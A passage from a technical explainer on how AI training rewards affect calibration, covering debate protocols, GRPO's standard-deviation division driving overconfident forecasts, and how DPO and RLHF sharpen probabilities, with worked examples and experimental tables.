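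Bowman's judge is supposed to stay at 50–50 if Alice argued better but didn't establish her answer. This separates the quality of the arguing from the state of the evidence. However, 50% can then mean either "one of these is right and I can't tell which" or "neither is right", and those call for very different levels of trust in Alice's answer.

Irving and colleagues let players choose their answers freely, so if Bob knew the answer was 408, he would say so and win. Debates between two wrong answers therefore shouldn't occur at equilibrium, but they will occur often during training, and one of the wrong answers will get the better reward. Debating a single answer avoids the problem, as when Alice defends a solution and Bob argues that it contains an error.

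### Aiming at the judge's belief

What if the players do have to state a number, and their reward depends on it? Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyzed a model of this kind. The true answer lies between 0 and 1 and depends on features of the world that the players know and the judge doesn't. The players state answers a₁ and a₂, and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, N features each. They can't lie about the features. The judge starts with correct general expectations, updates on each feature by the rules of probability, and ends with a belief b. The first player receives

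|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of that. The number closer to the judge's belief earns more, and the truth doesn't appear in the formula.

Truth-telling is favored if the question depends on at most N features, because either player can reveal all of them alone and lead the judge to the truth. Kovařík and Carey show that the debate can fail as badly as possible if the question depends on N + 1 features.

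In one of their examples, the question is whether an odd number of three switches are on. All three are on, so the answer is yes, and both players know it. Each player can reveal two features to the judge. The judge considers every setting equally likely, so the judge's belief stays at 50% as long as one switch is hidden. Suppose Alice answers 50% and Bob answers 100%. Bob can reveal only two switches, and Alice reveals irrelevant features. The judge ends at 50%, so Alice gains 0.5 and Bob loses 0.5. The best answer for two players who know the truth is therefore 50%. Across all settings of the switches, the answer is yes half the time, so the players' answers are perfectly calibrated but contain no information, like Ann's forecasts.

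Another of their examples shows the opposite problem. The question is whether ten switches are all on, and each player can reveal five. If all are on, the player arguing for the higher number can reveal five of them, while the other reveals nothing about the switches. With five switches still unknown, the judge believes the probability that all ten are on is 1 in 32, about 3%, so that is the best answer for the players to give. If any switch is off, the player arguing for the lower number reveals it, and the best answer is 0%. The players' answers therefore separate true from false perfectly, but 3% is far too low a probability when they give it only if the truth is yes. A judge who noticed that nobody had revealed a switch that was off could correct the number, but the judge in this model learns only from what the players reveal.

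The model also has a favorable case, in which each argument is a separate piece of evidence and the arguments' effects on the logarithm of the odds add up. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, or 0 units on this scale, one side has a single strong argument worth 3 units, and the other side has ten weak ones worth 0.5 each. After one round the judge is at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 units, or 92%. After ten rounds the judge is at 3 − 5 = −2 units, or 12%, which is the correct probability given all the evidence. The only equilibrium is for both players to state in advance the probability the judge will end up at. Their stated probabilities are therefore well calibrated if the debate is long enough for the judge to reach the correct probability, but in a one-round debate they would state 92%.

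Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether the rewards change a lot when the players speak in the opposite order. If they do, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

### Paying one player to find errors in another's probabilities

A player may know that an argument is flawed but be unable to find the flaw, a possibility these models leave out. For example, fast tests can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors, which can be practically impossible to find. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he usually challenges a true one and loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

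Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address it by letting Bob say how unsure he is. They first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. It goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, on average proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer.
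2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If Alice said "too low", she receives the new probability minus the old one, on average. If she said "too high", she receives the old minus the new.
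4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, starting from the probability Bob has just given it.
5. At the lowest level, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict, 1 or 0, takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose a claim holds if at least two of three tests pass. All three pass, and Alice knows it, but Bob gives the claim only a 40% chance. Alice says "too low". If Bob then treats the tests as independent and gives each a 90% chance of passing, his numbers imply 97% for the claim, and Alice scores the difference of 0.57. If he instead gives each test about 43%, which is consistent with 40% for the claim, Alice picks any test and says "too low" again. The human confirms that the test passes, and Alice scores 0.57 there, so Bob loses points for his error either way.

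Bob's stated uncertainty now affects the reward, which it did not when the rewards were r and 1 − r. In the last step, if Alice believes a claim is 70% likely and Bob says 50%, she says "too low" and expects to gain 0.20. Bob loses least by matching her belief, but only if Alice plays well. If she always said "too high", Bob would do best to report 0%.

In the prime example, suppose the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges. Bob gives the claim "no factor here" a 90% chance for each range, and gives Alice's overall claim close to 0%. If she picks a range and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average gain is zero. Bob doesn't need to find the factor, because 90% is the right probability for someone who can't find it.

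The protocol needs a form of calibration called outcome indistinguishability. Let f be any test that looks at a question, a set of answers and Bob's probabilities, and gives a number between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities pass if, for every f that takes little more computing than Alice has,

|average of f with the true answers − average of f with answers drawn from Bob's probabilities| < δ

for some small δ. Ordinary calibration corresponds to tests that select the claims Bob gave 70%, say, and count how many are true. Here Bob also has to pass tests that use anything Alice can work out about the claims. If he gave every claim the base rate, as Ann does, Alice could pick out those more likely to be true and profit from them. He therefore needs discrimination as well, but only as much as Alice has.

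### The stability condition and the guarantee

A dishonest Bob can protect himself with the same numbers as an honest one. Suppose the large number really is prime. Bob can still say 0% for the whole claim and 90% for each range, which are consistent. Alice knows that every range is free of factors, but whichever she picks, she gains only 0.1, because Bob's error of 100 points on the whole claim is only 10 points on each subclaim.

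Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this dilution with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10. Suppose instead that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning the conclusion would require flipping a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The protocol raises the stakes by a factor of ρ each round to make up for the dilution.

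If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, the protocol guarantees her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake against any Bob, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1/256. For every strategy of Alice's, there is also a Bob with moderately more computing power who holds her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, so wrong answers lower her reward. If she commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays his best response, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at equilibrium. Here ε is a small error allowance that also limits how often her arguments may be unstable or too hard for her to make. If her only arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct.

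The equilibrium theorem is about Alice's answers. Its proof uses a calibrated Bob, but constructs his probabilities with a procedure that uses the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, and experiments are needed to test whether training does. The computation Bob needs also grows so fast with the number of subclaims per step that each step can have only a few. The result holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular one. The theorem also takes the human's verdicts on the lowest-level claims as the truth. If people share a mistake about those claims, the players learn to give answers that follow from it.

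### A protocol without probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which Bob gives no probabilities. It covers the same class of stable arguments. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob uses the structure of her argument to calculate ρ, its sensitivity to errors. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random, using odds from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one.

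In the drug example, suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the studies support the drug when in fact no majority does. At least a quarter of the studies she lists as supportive must then be misdescribed, so a random draw from her list has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them. If she instead claims that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single error would overturn her conclusion. Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out, and the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

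With d levels, a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each debate. Li and colleagues prove that this holds for every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each player's best strategy whatever the other does, which the earlier protocol couldn't guarantee. Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgments on such an argument if it can only request them one at a time, without knowing how people reach them.

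Bob can now be useful without any idea which subclaims are false. His odds come from the form of the argument, so he needs neither calibration nor discrimination, and correct verdicts evidently don't require a calibrated debater. The share of debates Alice wins also isn't the probability that she is right. With ρ = 4 and three levels, she might win 63 out of 64 debates (98%) while defending a false claim. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that she is dishonest or her argument is unstable. At that win rate, 200 repetitions would produce at least one loss about 96% of the time.

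## Experiments on rewards compared within a group of answers

GRPO training compares a model's answers to a question only with one another. If the answers are probabilities and the reward is a proper score against the actual outcome, researchers can directly measure whether this comparison harms calibration. The experiments so far indicate that it does when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but not when it only subtracts the group's mean.

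### How rewards become advantages

GRPO is one of several reinforcement learning methods that make each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, an estimate of how much more reward it earns than the model's typical answer to that question. Three of these methods and a variant of GRPO each estimate the advantage differently.

| Method | Advantage of an answer with reward R |
|---|---|
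| PPO | R − reward predicted by a second network |
| RLOO | R − mean reward of the other answers |
| GRPO without standardization | R − mean reward of the whole group |
| GRPO | (R − mean reward of the whole group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε) |

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) doesn't compare an answer with any rival, so its reward is absolute. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO do without the second network by using the model's other answers as the benchmark.

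RLOO compares each answer's reward with the mean reward of the other answers in its group, much as the Peer score compares each forecaster with the others. The same argument shows that the honest report is still the best one. GRPO includes the answer's own reward in the mean, which makes each centered advantage (G − 1)/G times RLOO's, where G is the number of answers. In a group of four, this only makes every advantage a quarter smaller.

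The division is different. Suppose a model gives forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for an event whose true probability is 70%, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The averages in the table give a weight of 0.7 to the event happening and 0.3 to it not happening.

| Forecast | Centered, event happens | Centered, it doesn't | Centered, average | Standardized, event happens | Standardized, it doesn't | Standardized, average |
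|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −1.50 | +1.28 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.26 | +0.51 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.62 | −0.39 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +1.14 | −1.40 | +0.38 |

With centering alone, the honest forecast of 70% has the highest average advantage. After standardization, a forecast of 90% has the highest average advantage and that of the 70% forecast is slightly negative, so training would make the honest forecast less likely.

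The reason is that the four rewards vary less if the event happens (standard deviation 0.057) than if it doesn't (0.168). Before the division, a forecast of 90% loses 3.6 times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right. That ratio deters a forecaster who expects to be right 70% of the time from forecasting 90%. Dividing each group by its own standard deviation reduces the ratio to about 1.2, which is too little to deter her.

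### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared all four methods on two tasks. In both, the model stated the probability that the answer was yes, and its reward was the log score for the actual answer.

The first task used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0% and 100%, and the category was the only useful information about a question. A table of adjustable numbers replaced the language model. For each category, the table output one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%. The correct probability was the category's rate, which the table could represent almost exactly, so a failure to learn the rates had to come from the training method.

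Standard GRPO ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. The other methods' predictions ended up close to the true rates.

For the second task, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on the results of a biological experiment. Biologists had used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. Given the name of a gene and 15 marker genes describing a pattern of activity in the cell, the model estimated how likely it was that turning down the gene would strongly affect that pattern. Half of the examples were strong effects and half were clear non-effects, so the model's uncertainty came largely from its limited information about the genes. The test genes were not among those turned down in the training examples.

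| Method | ECE, artificial | AUROC, artificial | Accuracy, artificial | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without standardization | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem. PPO, the absolute method, was no better calibrated than the two methods that compare answers without dividing, so the comparison with rivals did no measurable harm to calibration in either task.

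Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether clipping caused the poor calibration. PPO and GRPO normally use clipping to limit how far the model can move during repeated updates on the same answers. On the artificial task, standard GRPO had the same ECE of 0.239 with no clipping, ordinary clipping and very tight clipping, while all the other methods stayed below 0.01.

Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated standard GRPO at the same late point in training as the others, so its CRISPR figure shows where training leads. Its score on validation questions had started to fall early in training, and a developer who stopped at the peak would have had a better model.

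### How much relabelling could repair

On the artificial task, relabelling the forecasts would remove the calibration error but would not restore the lost differences between categories. The GRPO-trained table was always 99% confident in its answer and was right 75.1% of the time. That gap of 0.239 accounts for its entire ECE, so reading every 99% as 75% and every 1% as 25% would bring the ECE to about zero. But the forecasts no longer distinguish a category with a rate of 55% from one with a rate of 95%, as in the contest for a single prize, so both would then read 75%.

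The Brier score measures the loss of calibration and the loss of discrimination together. If the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, always reporting the true rate gives an expected score of 0.167. The GRPO-trained table would score about 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 that Ann gets by answering 50% to everything. Relabelling would improve the score to 0.188, removing nearly three quarters of the excess over 0.167. The rest is due to lost discrimination, which also shows in the AUROC of 0.75 instead of 0.82.

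In the CRISPR task the loss of discrimination was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.72, so relabelling would probably fix most of what went wrong there. However, these measurements cover only the probabilities the model wrote. Qwen3-4B may have kept finer distinctions internally that its answers no longer expressed, and a value head like that of Kadavath and colleagues might detect them.

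### The target that standardization sets

The drift to 1% and 99% follows from a short calculation. Bereket and Leskovec gave an approximate version for yes-or-no questions, and Ye and colleagues proved a version for any number of outcomes.

Fix a question and the evidence about it. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k given that evidence, and S(p, k) the score of a report p if k happens. The model doesn't always give the same report, so its scores under outcome k have a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation σ(k). In a large group, a report p then has an expected standardized advantage of

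Σ q(k) × (S(p, k) − μ(k)) ÷ (σ(k) + ε)

where the sum runs over the outcomes. The means μ(k) don't depend on p, so they have no effect on which report is best. What remains is an expected score in which outcome k has the weight q(k) ÷ (σ(k) + ε) instead of q(k). Scaling these weights so that they add up to 1 turns them into a set of probabilities:

q̃(k) = [q(k) ÷ (σ(k) + ε)] ÷ Σ [q(j) ÷ (σ(j) + ε)]

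If S is strictly proper, the best report is therefore q̃, which Ye and colleagues describe as a tilted target. It equals q only if the spread σ is the same under every outcome. A very large ε would also make the tilt negligible, but they set ε to one millionth in their experiments.

Now take a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.7, a model whose reports cluster tightly around 0.7, and an ε small enough to ignore. Under any smooth proper score, 0.7 is the best report for someone who believes 0.7, so moving a tiny distance from it must leave the expected score unchanged:

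0.7 × (change in score if the event happens) + 0.3 × (change if it doesn't) = 0

The two changes must therefore have opposite signs and sizes in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7. Since the reports differ from one another only by such small movements, the spreads of the scores are in the same ratio. The tilted target is

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 0.3 + 0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 0.845

Once training has moved the reports to around 0.845, the spreads are in the ratio 0.155 to 0.845, and the target rises to about 0.93. When the reports reach that, it rises to about 0.97. Each new target's odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current reports. The true odds here are 7 to 3, so the target is always above the current reports. If the true probability is below one half, the target is always below them. Only a true probability of exactly one half produces no push in either direction.

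These numbers are calculated from the formula, not measured. The formula gives the direction of a single update in a very large group, and Ye and colleagues don't prove where training ends. But the formula does predict what Bereket and Leskovec observed on the artificial task, where every category went to the extreme on its own side of one half.

The calculation also explains why standard GRPO can seem to work at first. If the model's reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two spreads are equal by symmetry and the target is the true probability. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 reports for an event with a probability of 0.7. When the reports were evenly spread, the standardized advantages were close to the correct ones. When the reports gathered around 0.7, standardization inflated the advantages of the more confident reports, and it inflated them further when the reports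 were already overconfident. The pattern was similar for the Brier and log scores.

### Forecasts of real events

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, had encountered the same problem a few months earlier. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the Brier score as the reward and comparing forecasts in groups of four. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One answer included the conclusion "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth.

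Extreme forecasts aren't overconfident if the events are nearly certain, so these shares don't measure calibration by themselves. But a probability of zero is harder to defend for an event that is merely unlikely. Removing the division also made the model sometimes switch languages mid-sentence or write gibberish. With many more training questions and penalties for these errors, training reduced the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.054.

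Ye and colleagues ran a more controlled test with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model that searched a dated archive of news before each forecast. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events, in groups of 16 attempts. Two runs used the Brier score as the reward and two used the log score. The runs in each pair differed only in whether they used the division. The evaluation covered 230 later events, with four forecasts at each of several dates per event. For questions with several possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors and runs from 0 to 2.

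| Reward in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Log score with division | Log score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | −2.005 | −1.515 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | −2.127 | −1.542 |

The division made both scores worse, whichever one the model was trained on. The untrained model's Brier score was 0.731, so training with the division was worse than no training.

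Unusable answers account for part of the difference in the first row. The model with the division produced 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, each scored as the worst possible forecast, while the model without it produced 3. Leaving these out shrinks the gap in the Brier score from 0.09 to roughly 0.04. The second row is cleaner evidence, because both models produced about a dozen unusable answers and the gap remains about 0.09. When Ye and colleagues compared only cases where both models gave usable forecasts, the scores still differed significantly in both pairs, but accuracy did not.

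Most of the damage was to calibration rather than discrimination, so relabelling could probably repair more of it than on the artificial task. But the models trained with the division scored worse as training went on, and longer training might have pushed more of their forecasts to the same extreme values.

A forecasting model can also improve in both calibration and discrimination when its reward depends on beating its own other answers. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. They subtracted the mean reward of each group of eight forecasts from each forecast's reward, but didn't divide by the group's standard deviation. On 965 other questions, ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score and to 0.057 with the Brier score. AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.741 and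 0.751, respectively. The researchers didn't train a version with the division, so the experiment doesn't show how dividing would have affected this model.

The results do show a limit of proper scores as rewards. One of the five scores tested, Beta(8,8), is strictly proper but gives nearly all its weight to reports near 50%. Training with it reduced ECE only to 0.095. A model that reports 2% for an event with a 10% chance loses almost nothing under this score, so training does little to correct the error. Properness determines which report scores best, but not how strongly training pushes the model toward it. Each of the five main results comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences between scores may be due to chance.

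### More than two outcomes

On a yes-or-no question, reports clustered near the true probability always tilt the target toward overconfidence. Ye and colleagues caution that this doesn't always happen when there are more than two outcomes. They prove that the target becomes more extreme if the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise, dividing by the spread may flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another.

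Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three candidates in an election. Half of a model's answers give them 60%, 30% and 10%, and the other half give them 40%, 30% and 30%, so the answers are right on average. Under the Brier score, the spread of the scores is 0.14 if the first candidate wins, 0.06 if the second does and 0.26 if the third does. Dividing the probabilities the evidence supports by these spreads and rescaling gives a target of 38%, 54% and 8%. The division would therefore push the model toward the second candidate instead of the favorite, because the scores vary least when the second candidate wins.

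In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, which included both kinds of question, models trained with the division were overconfident overall. They gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they rated most likely, and were less well calibrated, than those trained without it. The proof also assumes that all answers in a group rest on the same evidence. In the experiment, each attempt ran its own searches, so the scores differed partly because the evidence differed. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the tilt.

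### Why developers divide, and a safer divisor

Standard GRPO scales rewards by dividing by their standard deviation within the group, which can help or hurt training. In *GDPO* (2026), small models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. After training with standard GRPO, one model used the correct format 76% of the time, but without the division it never did. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a reward model trained on preferences supplied noisy scores, and removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers.

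GRPO is often used on problems with right-or-wrong rewards, where the tilt toward false probabilities doesn't arise in this form. For these problems, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division changes how much easy and hard questions count during training, but the goal is still to solve all of them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) considers even this reweighting a bias and proposes removing the division.

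It also notes that reinforcement learning usually standardizes over a whole batch of questions, not separately for each one. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes a version for language models that subtracts each question's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. This should avoid most of the tilt. In the example with four forecasts, suppose the divisor is 0.1 whether or not the event happens. The average advantages are then 0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.25, and the honest forecast of 70% still has the highest.

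Any positive divisor that doesn't depend on the question's outcome or the forecast has this property, because it scales gains and losses equally. A batch's standard deviation nearly has it if the batch is large, since a single outcome barely affects it. Neither Bereket and Leskovec nor Ye and colleagues tested this version on forecasts, but their experiments separate the effects of GRPO's two steps. Subtracting the group's mean left the models calibrated, while dividing by a number that varied with the outcome made them overconfident.

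## Preference training: what comparisons leave out and how confidence changes

When researchers score forecasts against outcomes, each answer gets its own score before the training method compares it with others. Preference training usually starts with less information, because a comparison records only which of two answers a person or a judge model preferred, not whether either was good.

### Why comparisons can't show whether an answer is good

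Most preference training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

People split evenly between two answers with equal rewards. If one reward is higher by 1, 73% of people prefer that answer, and if it is higher by 2, 88% do. Adding a constant c to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preference, because it multiplies every term in the formula by exp(c), which cancels.

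Suppose 73% of people prefer 406 to 480 as the value of 17 × 24, although both are wrong. On another prompt, both answers are correct, and 73% prefer the one with the clearer explanation. Rewards of −4 and −5 for the first pair and 5 and 4 for the second fit these choices perfectly, but so do rewards of 5 and 4 for both pairs. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't show which set of rewards is right, because each one is between answers to the same prompt.

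*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two sets of rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, which the paper describes as a well-known gap in this family of models. Some earlier projects shifted the rewards to average zero on every prompt, to make them less variable. After such a shift, a typical answer to a question the model can't handle has the same reward as a typical answer to an easy one.

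A reward model uses one network for all prompts, so its rewards may still be roughly comparable between prompts if it has learned what good answers have in common. Where they aren't, comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't correct them. These comparisons would reveal more if one of the two answers were "I don't know". Judges who can tell whether the other answer is right, and who prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer but not to a right one, would show by their choice whether that answer is right.

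The same cancellation makes DPO possible. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. The model that does best gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability and Z is the number that makes the probabilities for this prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

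r(y) = β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO can therefore do without a reward model. It trains the language model directly to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − β ln(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l)))

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in rewards into a Bradley-Terry probability.

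This is convenient, because computing Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer. But a constant added to all the rewards affects only Z and leaves every probability π(y) unchanged, so Rafailov and colleagues can say that equivalent rewards also lead to the same trained model. The overall level of the rewards would help a reader judge whether the model's best answer is any good, though it wouldn't help a developer who only wants the model to write the best answer it can.

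The DPO loss also depends only on a ratio between two answers. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the ratio doubles and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which this often leaves even preferred answers with a probability near zero.

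### How rewards sharpen probabilities

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z here as well. In the form that Yang and colleagues use, the result is

log-odds after training = log-odds before + (r₁ − r₂) ÷ β

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Take a model that writes answer 1 60% of the time and answer 2 40% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. If the reward gap is twice β, training multiplies these odds by e², or about 7.4. The new odds are about 11, so the 60/40 split becomes about 92/8.

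| Reward gap in favor of answer 1, divided by β | Probability of answer 1, starting from 60% | Probability of answer 1, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 17% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 60% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 13% |
| 2 | 92% | 28% |
| 4 | 99% | 74% |

The table gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty, which actual training may not reach. Probabilities become more extreme when the reward favors the answer that was already more likely, as it often does if the model started out good. When the reward favors an unlikely answer, training can make the split more even, as in the move from 5% to 28%. Yang and colleagues point out that such a model has improved by DPO's measure, which is relative to the reference model, but still usually writes the answer people like less.

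A small β makes the effect very strong. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-reward answer. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model will write the preferred answer 73% of the time, matching people's preferences. If β is 0.1, it will write that answer more than 99.99% of the time, even though 27% of judges preferred the other one.

Having few comparisons of each pair of answers can add to this. If ten people compare the same two answers and seven choose the first, the Bradley-Terry model fits best with a reward gap of ln(7 ÷ 3), about 0.85. If only one person compares them, the chosen answer has won every comparison, so a larger gap always fits better. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis that found that the rewards implied by a DPO model do tend to grow without limit.

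The formula is the same for an absolute reward, so none of this requires a rival. Suppose a group of two-option questions look alike to a model, and answer A is right on 60% of them. The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1. Answer A then earns 0.6 on average and answer B earns 0.4. The gap of 0.2 is twice β, so a model that starts out choosing A 60% of the time ends up choosing it 92% of the time. This is Wagner and Abend's biased coin with a penalty added.

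The two kinds of reward can still cause different kinds of damage. In the example with right answers, a higher starting belief always leads to a higher trained probability, so the model's discrimination is intact, and anyone who knew β could convert 92% back to 60%. With preferences, the reward gap may come from tone or length. A model that starts at 60% ends at 92% if better style adds a gap of 2β, and a model that starts at 92% stays there if the answers don't differ in style. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the trained probability, so some discrimination is lost.

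### Calibrated about preferences, wrong about facts

A reward model is trained to predict which answer people will prefer, and its loss is the negative log score of those predictions. The log score is strictly proper, so training encourages calibration about preferences. When the model predicts a 70% chance that people will prefer one answer, they may well prefer it about 70% of the time.

A reward model that accurately predicts people's preferences isn't necessarily calibrated about truth. Suppose 80% of people prefer the wrong answer to a question because of a common misconception. A reward model that predicts this 80% exactly has a reward gap of ln 4 in favor of the wrong answer. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 4 to the tenth power, about a million. The language model will then repeat the misconception almost every time.

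Sharpening is useful when it favors the truth. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers about it, as a model that simply imitated people might. A reward that favors the correct answer fixes this by raising that answer's probability well above the share of people who believe it.

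### Early evidence from GPT-4 and Llama 2

OpenAI's GPT-4 report was the best-known early comparison of a large model's calibration before and after post-training, the stages that follow the initial training on text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy.

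In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* reported a similar pattern for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. RLHF generally made its token probabilities worse on two measures: ECE, and accuracy when the model may skip the questions it is least sure about.

In tests of the chat version, measured calibration depended on how confidence was estimated. On trivia questions, confidence estimated from how often the model gave its most common answer in ten attempts had an ECE of 0.151, compared with 0.071 for stated confidence. But stated confidence was a worse guide to which questions to skip. On science exam questions, asking for four possible answers with a probability for each reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.196 to 0.105 without further training.

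These comparisons can't show that preference training caused the damage. RLHF usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so comparing the first model with the last one measures the combined effect of both stages. The chat format may also affect confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it came from a user.

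### Reward models that favor high confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) isolated the preference stage better by comparing models from just before and just after it. The paper tested Llama3-8B before and after training with PPO, the reinforcement learning method that standard RLHF uses, and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings covered much of the scale before preference training, but nearly all of them were near the top afterwards.

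To find out why, Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line with a random confidence rating to each answer. Reward models saw each answer twice, once with a rating from 7 to 10 and once with a rating from 0 to 3. They consistently preferred the version with the high rating, both for answers people had preferred and for answers people had rejected. When the rejected answers had high ratings and the preferred answers had low ones, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before.

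Ordinary preference data rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models probably didn't learn this directly. They may have learned that people like assertive answers, then generalized from assertive wording to high confidence ratings.

Leng and colleagues next trained Llama3-8B in several ways. The table shows their average results over six tests, on which the models answered without reasoning first.

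| Version of Llama3-8B | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
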